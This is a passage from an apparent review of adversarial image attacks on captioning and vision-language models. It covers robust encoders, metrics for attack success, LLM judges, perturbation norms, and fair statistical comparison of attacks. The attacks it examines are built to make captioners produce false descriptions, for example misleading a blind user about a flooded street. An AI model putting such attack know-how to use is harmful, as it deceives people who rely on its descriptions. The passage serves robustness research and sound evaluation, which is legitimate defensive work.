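AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders, so size doesn't explain its lead over them. But it had far more adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the link to CLIP. Adversarial training of LLaVA also had to start from a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the average clean score on two captioning datasets from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the stronger attack near zero.

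On MSCOCO captions, AdvXLCLIP-L lowers the score on unaltered images by only about one point, compared with 13 for FARE-4. The drop for AdvXLCLIP-L is larger on other tests. On Flickr30k, the score on unaltered images falls from 79.4 to 71.9 with AdvXLCLIP-L and to 66.4 with FARE-4. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures falls from 42.9% to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and to 31.0% with FARE-4. For someone who uses a captioner to read medicine labels, FARE-4's loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures could easily outweigh its protection against rare attacks.

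If the defence is a retrained encoder, its weights are part of both the defence and the captioner, so an attacker who knows one partly knows the other. An attacker who knows only the kind of encoder may still benefit. Malik and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred well between two related robust encoders, AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H. Transfer between different encoder families was limited, even with the same language model.

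### Reporting attacks and defences together

An attack paper that includes a defence should state whether the attack was adapted to the defence. If an unadapted attack succeeds, the defence is weak, because an attacker who knows about it could do at least as well. If the unadapted attack fails, an adapted one may still succeed. The paper should report success rates on the same images for the unadapted attack without the defence, the unadapted attack with the defence, and an adapted attack with the defence.

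An evaluation should also run unaltered pictures through the defence. In the SmoothShift experiments, DPS alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on unaltered MSCOCO images from 115.1 to 104.2. Without that figure, readers could blame an untargeted attack for a drop in score that the defence caused.

A defence paper should report the captioner's lowest score under any attack as its main result, alongside the clean score on the same images. The adaptive attack should target the task the paper makes claims about. *ATAC* (2025) presents a defence for CLIP and includes adaptive attacks, but a result for CLIP can't replace a test on captions. If the defence is randomised, the paper should also state how many random draws the attacker averaged over.

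Defences compared in one table should all be tested against attackers with the same knowledge. The SmoothShift comparison also includes AdPO, an encoder trained to resist attack. At 4/255, AdPO scored 47.6 and SmoothShift scored 101.9. But all four retrained encoders in *Robust CLIP* scored above 95 on adversarial images made for the original model. AdPO's low score therefore looks like the result of an attack on AdPO itself, whereas the attacker in SmoothShift's test didn't know the defence was there.

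## How can one tell that a caption attack succeeded?

Suppose someone alters a photograph of a flooded street to make a captioner write "a quiet street on a sunny day". If the captioner writes exactly that, the attack has worked. If it writes "a calm road in bright sunshine", the caption misleads a blind user just as badly. If it writes "a flooded street on a rainy day", the attack has failed, because the caption is true. Yet several common measures of attack success score the true caption much higher than the one about the calm road.

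### What each criterion rewards

Exact match accepts only the target sentence. Xu and colleagues compare captions position by position and also report precision and recall, the shares of the output's and the target's words that are correct and in the right place. These measures give some credit for near misses. When their GEM attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell used targets with three words left unspecified, it succeeded 56% of the time, but on average 86% of the words at the specified positions were right. Counting by position can still be too harsh. If the target is "A quiet street on a sunny day", the output "A very quiet street on a sunny day" has only its first word in the right place, because "very" shifts all the words after it.

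Keyword criteria check only whether certain words appear somewhere in the caption. Overlap scores such as BLEU and METEOR give partial credit for whatever two captions share. METEOR also lowers the score when the matches are scattered, and CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection of captions. SPICE breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, and compares those.

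Zeng and colleagues use a simple version of METEOR in the first stage of their attack:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × [1 − 0.5 × (runs / matches)³]

Here precision is the share of the output's words that match words in the target, and recall is the share of the target's words that match words in the output. Matching words can be in any position, and a run is an unbroken sequence of them. The table compares the two captions with the target "a quiet street on a sunny day", counting only identical words as matches. "A flooded street on a rainy day" shares five of its seven words with the target, in three runs ("a", "street on a" and "day"), so its score is 0.714 × 0.892, or 0.64.

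| Criterion | "a flooded street on a rainy day" (true) | "a calm road in bright sunshine" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fails | fails |
| Target words in the right position | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Keywords "quiet", "street", "sunny" | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.49 | 0 |
| METEOR formula | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| SPICE, worked out by hand | 0.6 | 0 |

If the synonym dictionary lists "calm" for "quiet" and "road" for "street", the METEOR score of the "calm road" caption rises to 0.45, still below the true caption's score. The table omits CIDEr because it needs word frequencies from a whole collection of captions.

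CLIP similarity compares features instead of words, either between two texts or between a text and a picture. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it may also rate captions of a "sunny" street and a "rainy" street as similar, since both describe a street and its weather. Many recent papers therefore use a language model to judge the captions. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the judge is given the unaltered picture and the captions but never the altered picture, which might fool it too. The judge also has a different architecture from the victim model.

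The choice of score also changes how much damage an untargeted attack appears to do. Aafaq and colleagues scored the same attack, at their largest limit, in several ways on the smaller of their two simple captioners:

| Score | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 65.3 | 42.9 | 34% |
| METEOR | 22.3 | 10.9 | 51% |
| BLEU-4 | 22.9 | 5.8 | 75% |
| SPICE | 15.5 | 3.3 | 79% |
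| CIDEr | 77.0 | 10.1 | 87% |

BLEU-1 counts single words, and almost every caption contains "a" and "on". This is a simpler explanation for the small fall in BLEU-1 than theirs, which is that the captions' words changed little.

### How far the threshold moves the result

Aafaq and colleagues judged the success of targeted attacks both by exact match and by whether the METEOR score between the output and the target caption exceeded 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25. The table gives the success rates on Show-Attend-and-Tell at the smallest and largest limits they set on the image change.

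| Criterion | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR above 0.15 | 74.6% | 95.3% |
| METEOR above 0.20 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 58.6% | 81.5% |
| Exact match | 39.3% | 66.7% |

At the largest limit, the same attack succeeds 66.7% of the time when scored by exact match and 95.3% when scored by the loosest criterion. Relaxing the criterion raised the success rate more than allowing a change six times as large, since the attack at the smallest limit succeeds 74.6% of the time by the loosest criterion. The paper's main text reports these results for Show-and-Tell, but its tables list them under Show-Attend-and-Tell.

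One of the paper's examples shows what passes at each level. The target was "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground":

- Above 0.25: "a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen"
- Above 0.20: "a dog looks around while sitting in a room"
- Above 0.15: "a dog that is laying down on ground"
- Below 0.15, a failure: "a dog looking around with open mouth"

The caption that just passes omits the bottle and the dog's colours, and says the dog is lying down instead of sitting. It is hardly closer to the target than the one that fails. All four captions are successes if the attacker only wanted the captioner to report a dog, but failures if the bottle mattered too.

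A threshold of 0.15 is also low enough for some captions to pass by chance. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, captions of unaltered pictures had an average METEOR score of 0.201 against the target sentences. Their targets used words that the captioner tends to produce for similar pictures, which probably raised the overlap. In the transfer test by Chen and colleagues, mostly unrelated captions scored about 0.11. Aafaq and colleagues don't report how many unaltered photographs would have passed, so it isn't clear how much of the 95.3% is due to the attack.

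Their keyword results have the same gap. Among the attacks that failed at the largest limit, 96.2% of the captions contained at least one keyword and 90.7% contained three. They call such failures "acceptably successful". The keywords came from the target caption and also appeared among an image classifier's top three predictions, so they probably named prominent objects. To interpret these percentages, readers would need to know how often the same words appear in captions of the unaltered source photographs.

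### A wrong caption is not the target caption

*I See Dead People* evaluates its targeted attack only by how badly the new caption fits the original picture, so a targeted attack that always produced the same irrelevant sentence could score just as well. The targeted and untargeted versions score almost the same on this measure (0.161 and 0.166 at the smallest limit).

Even the fall from the original score is hard to interpret. According to the note to the results table, the score before the attack compares the image with a human-written caption, while the score afterwards concerns the model's output, so part of the drop may come from replacing a person's caption with a machine's. The paper also describes the measure both as a comparison of an image with a text and as a comparison of two captions. Comparing the output with the target caption before and after the attack would have shown more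 directly whether the attack succeeded.

*VisInject* (2026), a study of single perturbations meant to work on any picture, avoids this confusion by scoring separately how much the attack changed the response and whether the attacker's chosen content appeared in it. The tests of M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also measure closeness to the target. Both captions that the judge compares come from the victim model, so model mismatch does not limit the scores as it did in Chen and colleagues' transfer tests.

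In the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, 69% of the captions had at least a quarter of the human-chosen keywords, 50% had at least half, and 20% had all of them, while 60% of pairs passed the judge. An attacker who wants the model to mention the main object would care about the 69%, and one who needs a detailed false description would care about the 20%.

### Should gibberish count?

An attack can make a caption wrong by making it meaningless. When Xu and colleagues tried untargeted attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a picture of a tennis player got a caption that began "A girl green green" and repeated "green" to the end. A surfing picture got "A woman is holding a dog is playing a blue bird in the water".

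Their explanation is that a classifier pushed away from one label always outputs another, whereas every sensible caption has a huge number of meaningless word sequences around it. They conclude that counting how many captions such an attack fools makes no sense, so they give no success rate.

Counting nonsense, fluent falsehoods and harmless rewordings separately would be more informative than counting them together. A blind user who hears "green green green" gets no description, and a developer would want to know how often this happens. But the user can also tell that something is wrong, which they can't with a fluent false caption.

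An average score doesn't show whether an attack made captions absurd, misleading or just vague. The transfer attack of Yu and colleagues lowered a captioner's CIDEr score from 133.3 to 56.3 and its SPICE score from 23.8 to 11.9, but any of these changes could have caused the drops.

### Clean baselines and reused metrics

Text similarity rarely starts from zero. With CLIP's text encoder, captions of unaltered pictures had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the target sentences in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues. A reader who doesn't know this might take 0.8 for a fairly complete success. A better measure is how much of the available gap an attack closes:

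share of gap closed = (score after attack − clean score) / (1 − clean score)

A similarity of 0.8 closes only 44% of the gap. The next table uses the formula to compare Ask, Attend, Attack with Zeng and colleagues' run of the encoder-only attack from *I See Dead People*, both on ViT-GPT2 at the larger perturbation budget.

| Score | Unaltered images | Encoder-only attack | Ask, Attend, Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
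| CLIP text similarity | 0.64 | 0.821 (50% of gap) | 0.952 (87%) |
| METEOR | 0.201 | 0.414 (27%) | 0.696 (62%) |
| BLEU | 0.24 | 0.396 (21%) | 0.658 (55%) |
| SPICE | 0.156 | 0.32 (19%) | 0.634 (57%) |

The CLIP row also favours Ask, Attend, Attack, which uses the same CLIP similarity in its last stage to decide which candidate images to keep. An attack that tries thousands of images and keeps those with the highest scores will partly select for the encoder's mistakes, such as a caption that CLIP wrongly rates as close to the target. This inflates its final CLIP score and gives it an unfair advantage over an attack that never optimised that score.

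Using CLIP text similarity in both the search and the evaluation probably doesn't change the conclusion here, because Ask, Attend, Attack also leads clearly on BLEU and SPICE, which play no part in its search. The encoder-only attack didn't optimise CLIP text similarity, yet it also scores much better on CLIP than on the other metrics. Most of the difference between the rows therefore seems to come from how CLIP scores are distributed. Readers can check this only because Zeng and colleagues reported other metrics as well as CLIP.

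A judge can also be one of the victims, as in the M-Attack-V2 tests, where GPT-6.1 Sol judges all the captions. This is less serious than optimising the judge's score, because the attack doesn't query the judge while making an image. But the judge may still match captions more readily when they use its own phrasing, and adding a second judge from another company would be a simple way to check.

Failed attacks can serve as a rough baseline when a paper doesn't test unaltered pictures. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the first stage of Zhao and colleagues' attack met the judge's threshold of 0.3 for at most 3% of pairs on the three main victims. But 13% to 17% of its captions reached the loosest keyword threshold, presumably because the source and target pictures had something in common by chance. By that baseline, the judge's threshold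 accepts few unrelated captions, but the loosest keyword test accepts a fair number.

Untargeted attacks also need a clean baseline, since captioners make mistakes even on unaltered images. In their main tests, which involve matching images with texts, Yu and colleagues count only the cases the model got right before the attack. The same rule would work for captions if an automated judge or a person first checked the captions of the unaltered images.

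### Do metrics and model judges agree with people?

*VELA* (2025), which proposes a metric for long captions, cites several studies that found only a weak correlation between human ratings and the overlap scores BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared many metrics with human ratings and found a large gap between rule-based metrics and newer ones. According to *Rigel* (2026), metrics trained on human ratings agree well with people on the standard test sets, but most of those sets contain short captions. The paragraph-long descriptions that assistants write are harder to score.

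Language models seem to be better judges. *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025) reports that CLAIR, which uses GPT-4 to rate a caption against reference captions, agreed with people much more closely than SPICE or CLIP-based metrics did. The comparison in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* favoured FLEUR, a judge that is also given the image. For a targeted attack, a judge that compares two texts may be enough, since the target is a sentence. Comparing texts may not be enough for an untargeted attack, because the judge has to decide whether the caption is true.

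More recent checks suggest that LLM judges are better at ranking models than at scoring them. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) had three people score 120 descriptions of scientific figures by four models, and compared the results with a GPT-4o judge. The two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.80, which with four models means they differed only in the order of two adjacent models. But the judge's average scores differed from the human ones by 9.4 points out of 100 for one model and 25.6 for another, whereas two people scoring the same description differed by 7.6 points on average.

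*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on measurements of how uncertain judges' scores are. The same judge's uncertainty intervals were 4.5 times narrower on a captioning set with at least three human ratings per caption than on a mixture of 14 tasks with one rating per item. The difference may come from the task, the better ratings or both.

Most transfer papers count an attack as successful if the judge's score passes a fixed threshold, so a judge that is 10 or 20 points too generous could change the success rate a great deal. VISTA's success rate on GPT-5, for example, fell from 97% at a threshold of 0.3 to 45% at 0.7. A finding that one attack beats another under the same judge is more reliable than either attack's success rate.

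Model judges make recognisable mistakes. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of questions about pictures, four people rated whether GPT-5-mini had judged 250 answers appropriately. The correlation was 0.82, and most disagreements arose because the judge had matched keywords superficially or been too lenient. Both errors would inflate an attack's success rate. The raters reviewed the judge's decisions instead of scoring the answers from scratch, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

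Human labels can be wrong too. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) checked two benchmarks for judge models, found many errors in the human labels of which answer was better, and corrected them before using the data.

Some papers describe a model as a stand-in for a person. *VisInject* compares its judge, DeepSeek, with "human" labels that Claude Opus 4.7 produced. On 110 pairs of responses, DeepSeek never reported the attacker's content where Claude found none, and it rated the amount of disruption one level lower on about 30% of pairs. The two models mostly agree, but they could make the same mistakes.

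The human studies above mainly concern ordinary captions and answers. An attacked caption may mix details from the source picture and the target, such as a quiet street with water in it, and people might disagree with a judge more often about such captions.

### What to report

A targeted attack needs one strict success criterion, either an exact match with the target caption or the presence of every keyword that matters to the attacker. Experimenters should choose the keywords before they see any outputs. Exact match makes sense for a single captioner that writes short sentences, but it is too strict for assistants, which rarely word a description the same way twice.

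The second measure should compare meanings, using a model that took no part in the attack. If CLIP guided the search, a different model should grade the result. A judge model from a different developer than the victim model's is a reasonable default, and the paper should publish the judge's prompt and give results at several thresholds. For an untargeted attack, the judge should receive the original picture and classify the caption as true, false or meaningless.

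Both measures need a clean baseline, which takes little work. The experimenters caption the unaltered images with the same victim model and score those captions against the same targets. If 15% of the clean captions pass, an attack success rate of 20% is only five percentage points above the baseline.

Finally, people should check a sample that includes failures as well as successes, without knowing what the judge decided. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 captions, and the checkers read 50 that passed and 50 that failed. They accept 45 of the captions that passed and 5 of those that failed. The corrected success rate is

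0.6 × 45/50 + 0.4 × 5/50 = 0.58

With so few captions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a judge that is far too lenient, but not to confirm that one attack beats another by three points.

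## What must be equal before two attacks with the same knowledge can be compared?

Even when two attackers know the same things about a captioner and define success the same way, their success rates can't be compared if one changed the pictures more, searched for longer, picked easier photographs or attacked a different trained copy of the captioner. These differences can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Show-and-Fool succeeded 95.8% of the time in the paper that introduced it, but only 66% when other researchers reran it with their own settings.

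### Putting image changes on one scale

Papers report the size of a perturbation with different norms, pixel ranges and image sizes. An L2 norm converts to a typical change per pixel value as follows:

root-mean-square change = (L2 norm / √n) × (255 / width of the pixel range)

Here n is the number of pixel values, three for each pixel of a colour picture. The result is in grey levels, which are single steps on the 0–255 scale.

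For exact captions, Chen and colleagues report a mean L2 norm of 2.213 on pixel values from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. They don't give the image size, but Inception-v3 normally takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. That makes n = 268,203 and √n about 518, so

(2.213 / 518) × (255 / 2) = 0.54 grey levels

With 224 by 224 pictures the answer would be 0.73, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size.

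Zeng and colleagues allow Ask, Attend, Attack a mean absolute change of 25. They don't state the pixel scale either, but a mean of 25 is possible only on a scale like 0–255. For any perturbation,

mean absolute change ≤ root-mean-square change ≤ largest change

The root-mean-square change is therefore at least 25 grey levels, at least 45 times that of Show-and-Fool. The next table converts some other published figures, assuming 299 by 299 pictures wherever a paper gives an L2 norm.

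| Attack | Published size | Pixel range | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, exact caption | L2 of 2.213 | −1 to 1 | 0.54 |
| Show-and-Fool, as rerun by Xu and colleagues | L2 of 1.742 | 0 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Aafaq and colleagues, largest limit, Show-and-Tell | L2 of 6.555 | −1 to 1 | 1.6 |
| Iterative fast gradient sign method on the classifier | L2 of 15.596 | −1 to 1 | 3.8 |
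| Typical transfer attack on a commercial model | L-infinity of 16/255 | 0 to 1 | at most 16 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | mean of 25 | 0 to 255 | at least 25 |

In the first two rows, the attack with the smaller published number made the larger change. The L2 norm of a change also grows with the size of the picture. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of one grey level has an L2 norm of 1.5 on a 224 by 224 picture and 3.8 on a 640 by 480 picture.

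No conversion makes two differently shaped perturbations equal. Changing every value by 10 grey levels and changing 1% of the values by 100 both give a root-mean-square change of 10, but the mean changes are 10 and 1. Li and colleagues report that AICAttack, which changes a few pixels a lot, outperformed GEM and Show-and-Fool. On BLIP it alters 1,000 pixels by up to 50 grey levels. In a 384 by 384 picture, the mean change is then at most 0.34 grey levels, while the root-mean-square change can reach 4.1. AICAttack could therefore make a smaller change than Show-and-Fool by one measure and a change seven times as large by another. A fair comparison would report at least two of the three measures for both attacks.

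Some papers don't state the pixel range or give enough information to infer it. The smallest L-infinity limit in *I See Dead People* is 0.05, which is about 13 grey levels if values run from 0 to 1 and about 6 if they run from −1 to 1.

The images from both attacks should also be saved as ordinary image files before the test. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that several studies test images stored as floating-point numbers, and recommend saving them as PNG or JPG first. Suppose the original pixels are whole numbers and the changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.54 grey levels, the typical change in Show-and-Fool. Rounding when the file is saved would cancel about 64% of these changes, but would hardly affect an attack that moves most values by 25.

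### Curves instead of single points

Most attacks have a setting that trades distortion for success, so one attack can produce almost any success rate. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues varied the distortion penalty λ while attacking Show-Attend-and-Tell with complete target captions.

| λ | GEM: success, mean L2 | Structural support vector machine: success, mean L2 |
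|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6%, 8.64 | 98.5%, 9.27 |
| 0.01 | 99.5%, 7.67 | 98.2%, 8.21 |
| 0.1 | 99.3%, 4.28 | 98.1%, 5.17 |
| 1 | 94.0%, 1.69 | 92.5%, 2.51 |
| 10 | 41.3%, 0.75 | 41.4%, 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.2%, 0.27 | 1.2%, 0.29 |

GEM's success rate ranges from 1.2% to 99.6%. Near the top of the table, a change in the penalty that halves the distortion lowers success by only 0.3 percentage points, but between λ = 1 and λ = 10, success drops by 53 points. A paper that reported only λ = 0.001 would not show that GEM can do nearly as well with half the distortion.

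Using the same λ for both methods doesn't make them equal, because λ weighs distortion against a different loss in each. At λ = 10, the support vector machine is very slightly ahead, but its mean distortion is 36% larger. Linear interpolation between GEM's two nearest points puts GEM at about 57% for the same distortion, well ahead of the support vector machine's 41%. Xu and colleagues decline to name a winner because the support vector machine has a second constant that also affects its results.

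A better way to present such results is a success–distortion curve:

S(d) = share of images for which the attack succeeds with a perturbation of size d or less

If one attack's curve is above the other's at every d, that attack is better at any budget. If the curves cross, which attack is better depends on how much change the attacker is allowed to make. The sweep by Xu and colleagues only approximates this curve, since each row averages over images with different amounts of distortion. To draw the exact curve, the experimenter needs the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

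The curve also avoids a problem with averaging L2 distance over successful attacks only. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 easy images with a mean L2 distance of 2. Attack B makes the same changes to those 50 and also succeeds on 40 harder images with a mean of 6. B's overall mean is 3.8, which makes B look worse even though it matches A on the easy images and succeeds on more. Average query counts have the same problem when they leave out failures.

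### How Show-and-Fool fell from 95.8% to 66%

To compare their methods with Show-and-Fool, Xu and colleagues ran all of them on one copy of Show-and-Tell. Show-and-Fool did much worse than it had in the original paper:

| | Original test | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 images, one target each | 1,000 images, five targets each |
| Distortion trade-off | Searched separately for each image | Fixed at 1 |
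| Images in the mean L2 | Successes only | All |
| Mean L2 as published | 2.213 | 1.742 |
| Mean L2 on pixels from −1 to 1 | 2.213 | 3.485 |
| Success | 95.8% | 65.9% |

These figures, including the 95.8%, are for the loss based on the margin between logits. A simpler loss that only maximises the target words' logits succeeded in 52.3% of the rerun's attempts.

The main cause is probably that the rerun didn't search for c, the trade-off setting. It fixed c at 1, so it resembles only the first round of Show-and-Fool's search. When that round failed on an image, the original test tried again, with c as high as 10,000.

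A second setting, the margin, may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used a margin of 1, so their loss stops rewarding a larger lead once a target word is ahead by that much. Xu and colleagues set what they call the slack constant of Show-and-Fool's margin to 10,000, the default in Show-and-Fool's code. If this is the same margin, the rerun kept increasing the lead of target words that were already far enough ahead, which would add unnecessary distortion.

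Part of the difference in distortion arises because the original attack's mean L2 of 2.2 leaves out the 4.2% of images on which it failed. Those images had a mean L2 of 23.31 at the largest c, and including them would raise the overall mean to 3.1.

In the rerun, GEM scored highest, at 71.3%, but its mean distortion was 35% larger than that of Show-and-Fool. Xu and colleagues say that similar settings don't clearly show which method is better. The rerun was fair in using one model and one set of images, but it would have been fairer to also tune every attack with the same effort and compare the resulting curves.

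### The same captioner in a different copy

A name such as Show-and-Tell refers to a design, and each developer who trains it gets different weights. In the main tests by Xu and colleagues, GEM succeeded against Show-and-Tell in 44.0% of attempts, compared with the 71.3% in the rerun. They attribute the gap to different checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights).

The rerun changed the code and settings as well as the checkpoint. The main tests used PyTorch, while the rerun used TensorFlow code based on Show-and-Fool's. The rerun also raised the penalty λ from 0.1 to 1 and used a different method to keep pixels in range. A heavier penalty normally lowers success, so the change in λ can't easily explain the 27-point rise, and the checkpoint and the code are more likely causes.

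The support vector machine's results are evidence against a simple checkpoint effect. If the second copy were just easier to attack, this method should have improved too, but it succeeded in 49.2% of the main attempts and 50.0% of those in the rerun. Its mean L2 rose from 1.76 to 4.79, although the 1.76 may be a misprint, since the other values in its row are all between 4.5 and 5. The new code may have happened to suit GEM better. Running the same code with the same λ on both copies would separate the effect of the code from that of the checkpoint.

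Pretrained image models can also differ under the same name. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that torchvision, a library that distributes them, has updated its weights for the ResNet family, and that the new versions are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. If two papers both say they attacked ResNet-50, one may therefore have attacked a harder model than the other. Papers can avoid this ambiguity by giving the exact version of the weights, which takes one line.

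### The same images and targets

*I See Dead People* tests its attack at four limits and gives the CLIP score before and after each. These are the untargeted results:

| Limit | Before attack | After attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.166 | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 | 0.182 | 0.097 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.189 | 0.175 |

The score before the attack can't depend on the limit, because the picture hasn't been altered yet, but it varies from 0.273 to 0.364. Random sampling of images can't explain this range, because each mean covers 1,000 images with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which gives a standard error of about 0.001. Something else must have changed between the rows, perhaps the selection of images or the reference captions.

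As a result, the rows can't be compared directly. The limit of 0.1 looks best by the score after the attack, but 0.3 looks best by the drop in score. *I See Dead People* suggests that large perturbations leave visible artefacts, which make the captioner more cautious. That may be true, but confirming it would require testing all four limits on the same pictures.

The most widely quoted comparison of encoder-only attacks has larger problems. Aafaq and colleagues compare their attack, which targets an internal layer, with the two attacks from the Show-and-Fool paper that target the classifier's label. They report success rates of 66.7% for their own attack and 22.4% and 34.5% for the others, and say that all three used Show-and-Tell.

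Their 66.7% doesn't match the rest of the paper. The detailed results for Show-and-Tell give 64.1% for exact captions at the largest limit, with the same mean L2 of 6.555 that appears in the comparison. The 66.7% belongs to Show-Attend-and-Tell, where the mean L2 was 10.655. Correcting the figure lowers the lead by only 2.6 points, but several other things differ as well:

- The older experiment used photographs from ImageNet and the newer one photographs from MSCOCO.
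- The targets were random ImageNet labels in one experiment and a randomly chosen photograph from a target class in the other.
- The older test required only one word related to the target label, while the newer one required an exact match with the target photograph's caption.

The older criterion can be hard to meet, although Aafaq and colleagues describe it as very weak, which makes their lead look more impressive. Given a real photograph of a terrapin, a captioner trained on MSCOCO may produce a caption that mentions a bird or describes only the surroundings. Nobody reports how often Show-and-Tell's captions for genuine photographs include the ImageNet label. If they did so only half the time, a success rate of 34.5% would be about 70% of what a perfect attack could achieve. Exact match has no such ceiling, because the captioner has already produced the target caption once.

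The internal layer is probably still the better target. To measure the advantage, an experimenter would attack the label in one run and the internal layer in another, using the same source and target photographs, budget and criterion. The *VEAttack* comparison of class token and patch features, described earlier, has this design.

### Equal effort

Attackers with the same access may also use very different amounts of computing time. Xu and colleagues report 95 seconds per image for GEM on Show-Attend-and-Tell and 28 for the support vector machine method. In the time GEM takes for one attempt, an attacker could run the other method with three values of λ and keep the best result. That might cancel GEM's lead of about one percentage point in success rate. Timings also depend on code and hardware. Chaturvedi and Garain timed the same two attacks at 21 and 19 seconds.

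For Show-and-Fool, the published time of 38 seconds covers 1,000 optimisation steps, which is one round of the search for c. The full search of five rounds would take about 190 seconds, close to the 178 seconds that Chaturvedi and Garain measured. The 95.8% success rate comes from the full search, so quoting it beside the 38 seconds understates the time needed by a factor of about five.

Studies of image classifiers have looked at unequal conditions more systematically. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. When they gave one of these older attacks surrogate models, so that both attackers had the same resources, the older attack improved enough to overturn the original paper's claim.

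They also developed attacks for victims that return confidence scores for only the top few labels. These were the best known attacks for this setting, but still did worse than attacks that see only the predicted label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the shortfall must come from the methods, not the access.

Suya and colleagues object to the common practice of equalising effort by giving every transfer attack the same number of iterations. A real attacker has a deadline, and some attacks complete many more iterations than others in the same time. When they fixed the running time instead, some of these attacks reached higher success rates than they had in the usual test.

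In a 2026 review, Wang and colleagues reran more than 100 transfer attacks on classifiers. Most of the untargeted ones used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten iterations. VMI-FGSM, an older attack that steadies each step by averaging gradients from nearby points, succeeded 52.7% of the time on average across 13 models and defences, including the surrogate. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, 10 had a lower average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out relevant baselines.

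However, this benchmark gives every attack the same number of iterations, a practice that Suya and colleagues criticise. Ten iterations take 210 gradient computations for an attack that averages the gradients at the image and 20 nearby points, but only ten for a plain momentum attack. Some of the weaker newer attacks might therefore look better if every method had the same running time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks succeed more often by using more computation, and they ask future papers to report the amount used.

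The review also shows that the ranking of attacks can depend on the victim, so a ranking from one victim may not hold for another. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the picture, beat TIM, which shifts it, by 27.5% to 15.3% on a vision transformer. But TIM beat DIM by 32.3% to 19.9% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the picture first.

For attacks that query the victim, a shared limit on queries is the natural equivalent of a shared time limit. The driving contest described by Zhang and colleagues had one. Each team could submit at most twice a day, which allowed about 40 submissions over the 20 days of the final phase. Every team attacked the same 200 scenes, and for each question the organisers computed

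score = (100 − correctness of the answer) × image similarity × 0.99^(characters added to the question)

A formula like this makes attacks with different distortion comparable by fixing how much extra error makes up for a loss of image similarity. An error score of 80 with a similarity of 0.9 earns 72 points, and so does an error score of 90 with a similarity of 0.8. The ranking is only as meaningful as that trade-off, and it didn't carry over well from the first phase to the final one. The team in first place after the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place finished second. The final phase added a hidden model and new scenes, and teams could change their attacks, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed to the changes in rank.

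### Is the difference larger than chance?

The top two teams in the contest's final ranking were 0.70 points apart. Zhang and colleagues mention that identical submissions could receive slightly different scores because the models involved were partly random. They don't say how much the scores could vary, so it isn't clear that the winner's attack was better than the runner-up's.

For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is

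±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Show-and-Fool's 95.8% success rate with one loss, measured on 1,000 images, has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The 95.4% for its other loss is well within that margin, so these results don't show that one loss succeeds more often.

Attempts on the same image aren't fully independent, since some pictures are easier to attack than others. Xu and colleagues made 5,000 attempts on 1,000 images. With k targets per image and a correlation r between their outcomes, the number of independent attempts is roughly

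5,000 / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r were 0.2, this would come to about 2,800, and the margin for GEM's 71.3% would be 1.7 points instead of 1.3.

Experimenters can get much more precise comparisons by running both attacks on the same images and looking at where they disagree. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80% of 1,000 images and attack B on 77%. If these were two separate sets of images, the margin on the 3-point difference would be 3.6 points, and A's lead could be chance. Now suppose both attacks used the same images, with 60 on which only A succeeded and 30 on which only B did. The standard error of the difference is then

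√(60 + 30 − (60 − 30)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0094

The margin shrinks to 1.8 points, so the same 3-point lead is now convincing. This calculation needs each image's outcome, which is a good reason to publish those outcomes as well as the average.

Testing on more images doesn't remove the randomness in the attack itself. Evolutionary searches start from random populations, and Aafaq and colleagues train each generator towards one randomly chosen target photograph. A different target might noticeably change the result for every picture in the class. The captioning papers compared here report neither confidence intervals nor repeated runs for their main results. The plus-or-minus figures in *I See Dead People* are standard deviations across images, so they show how much results vary from picture to picture, not how much the average would vary between runs.

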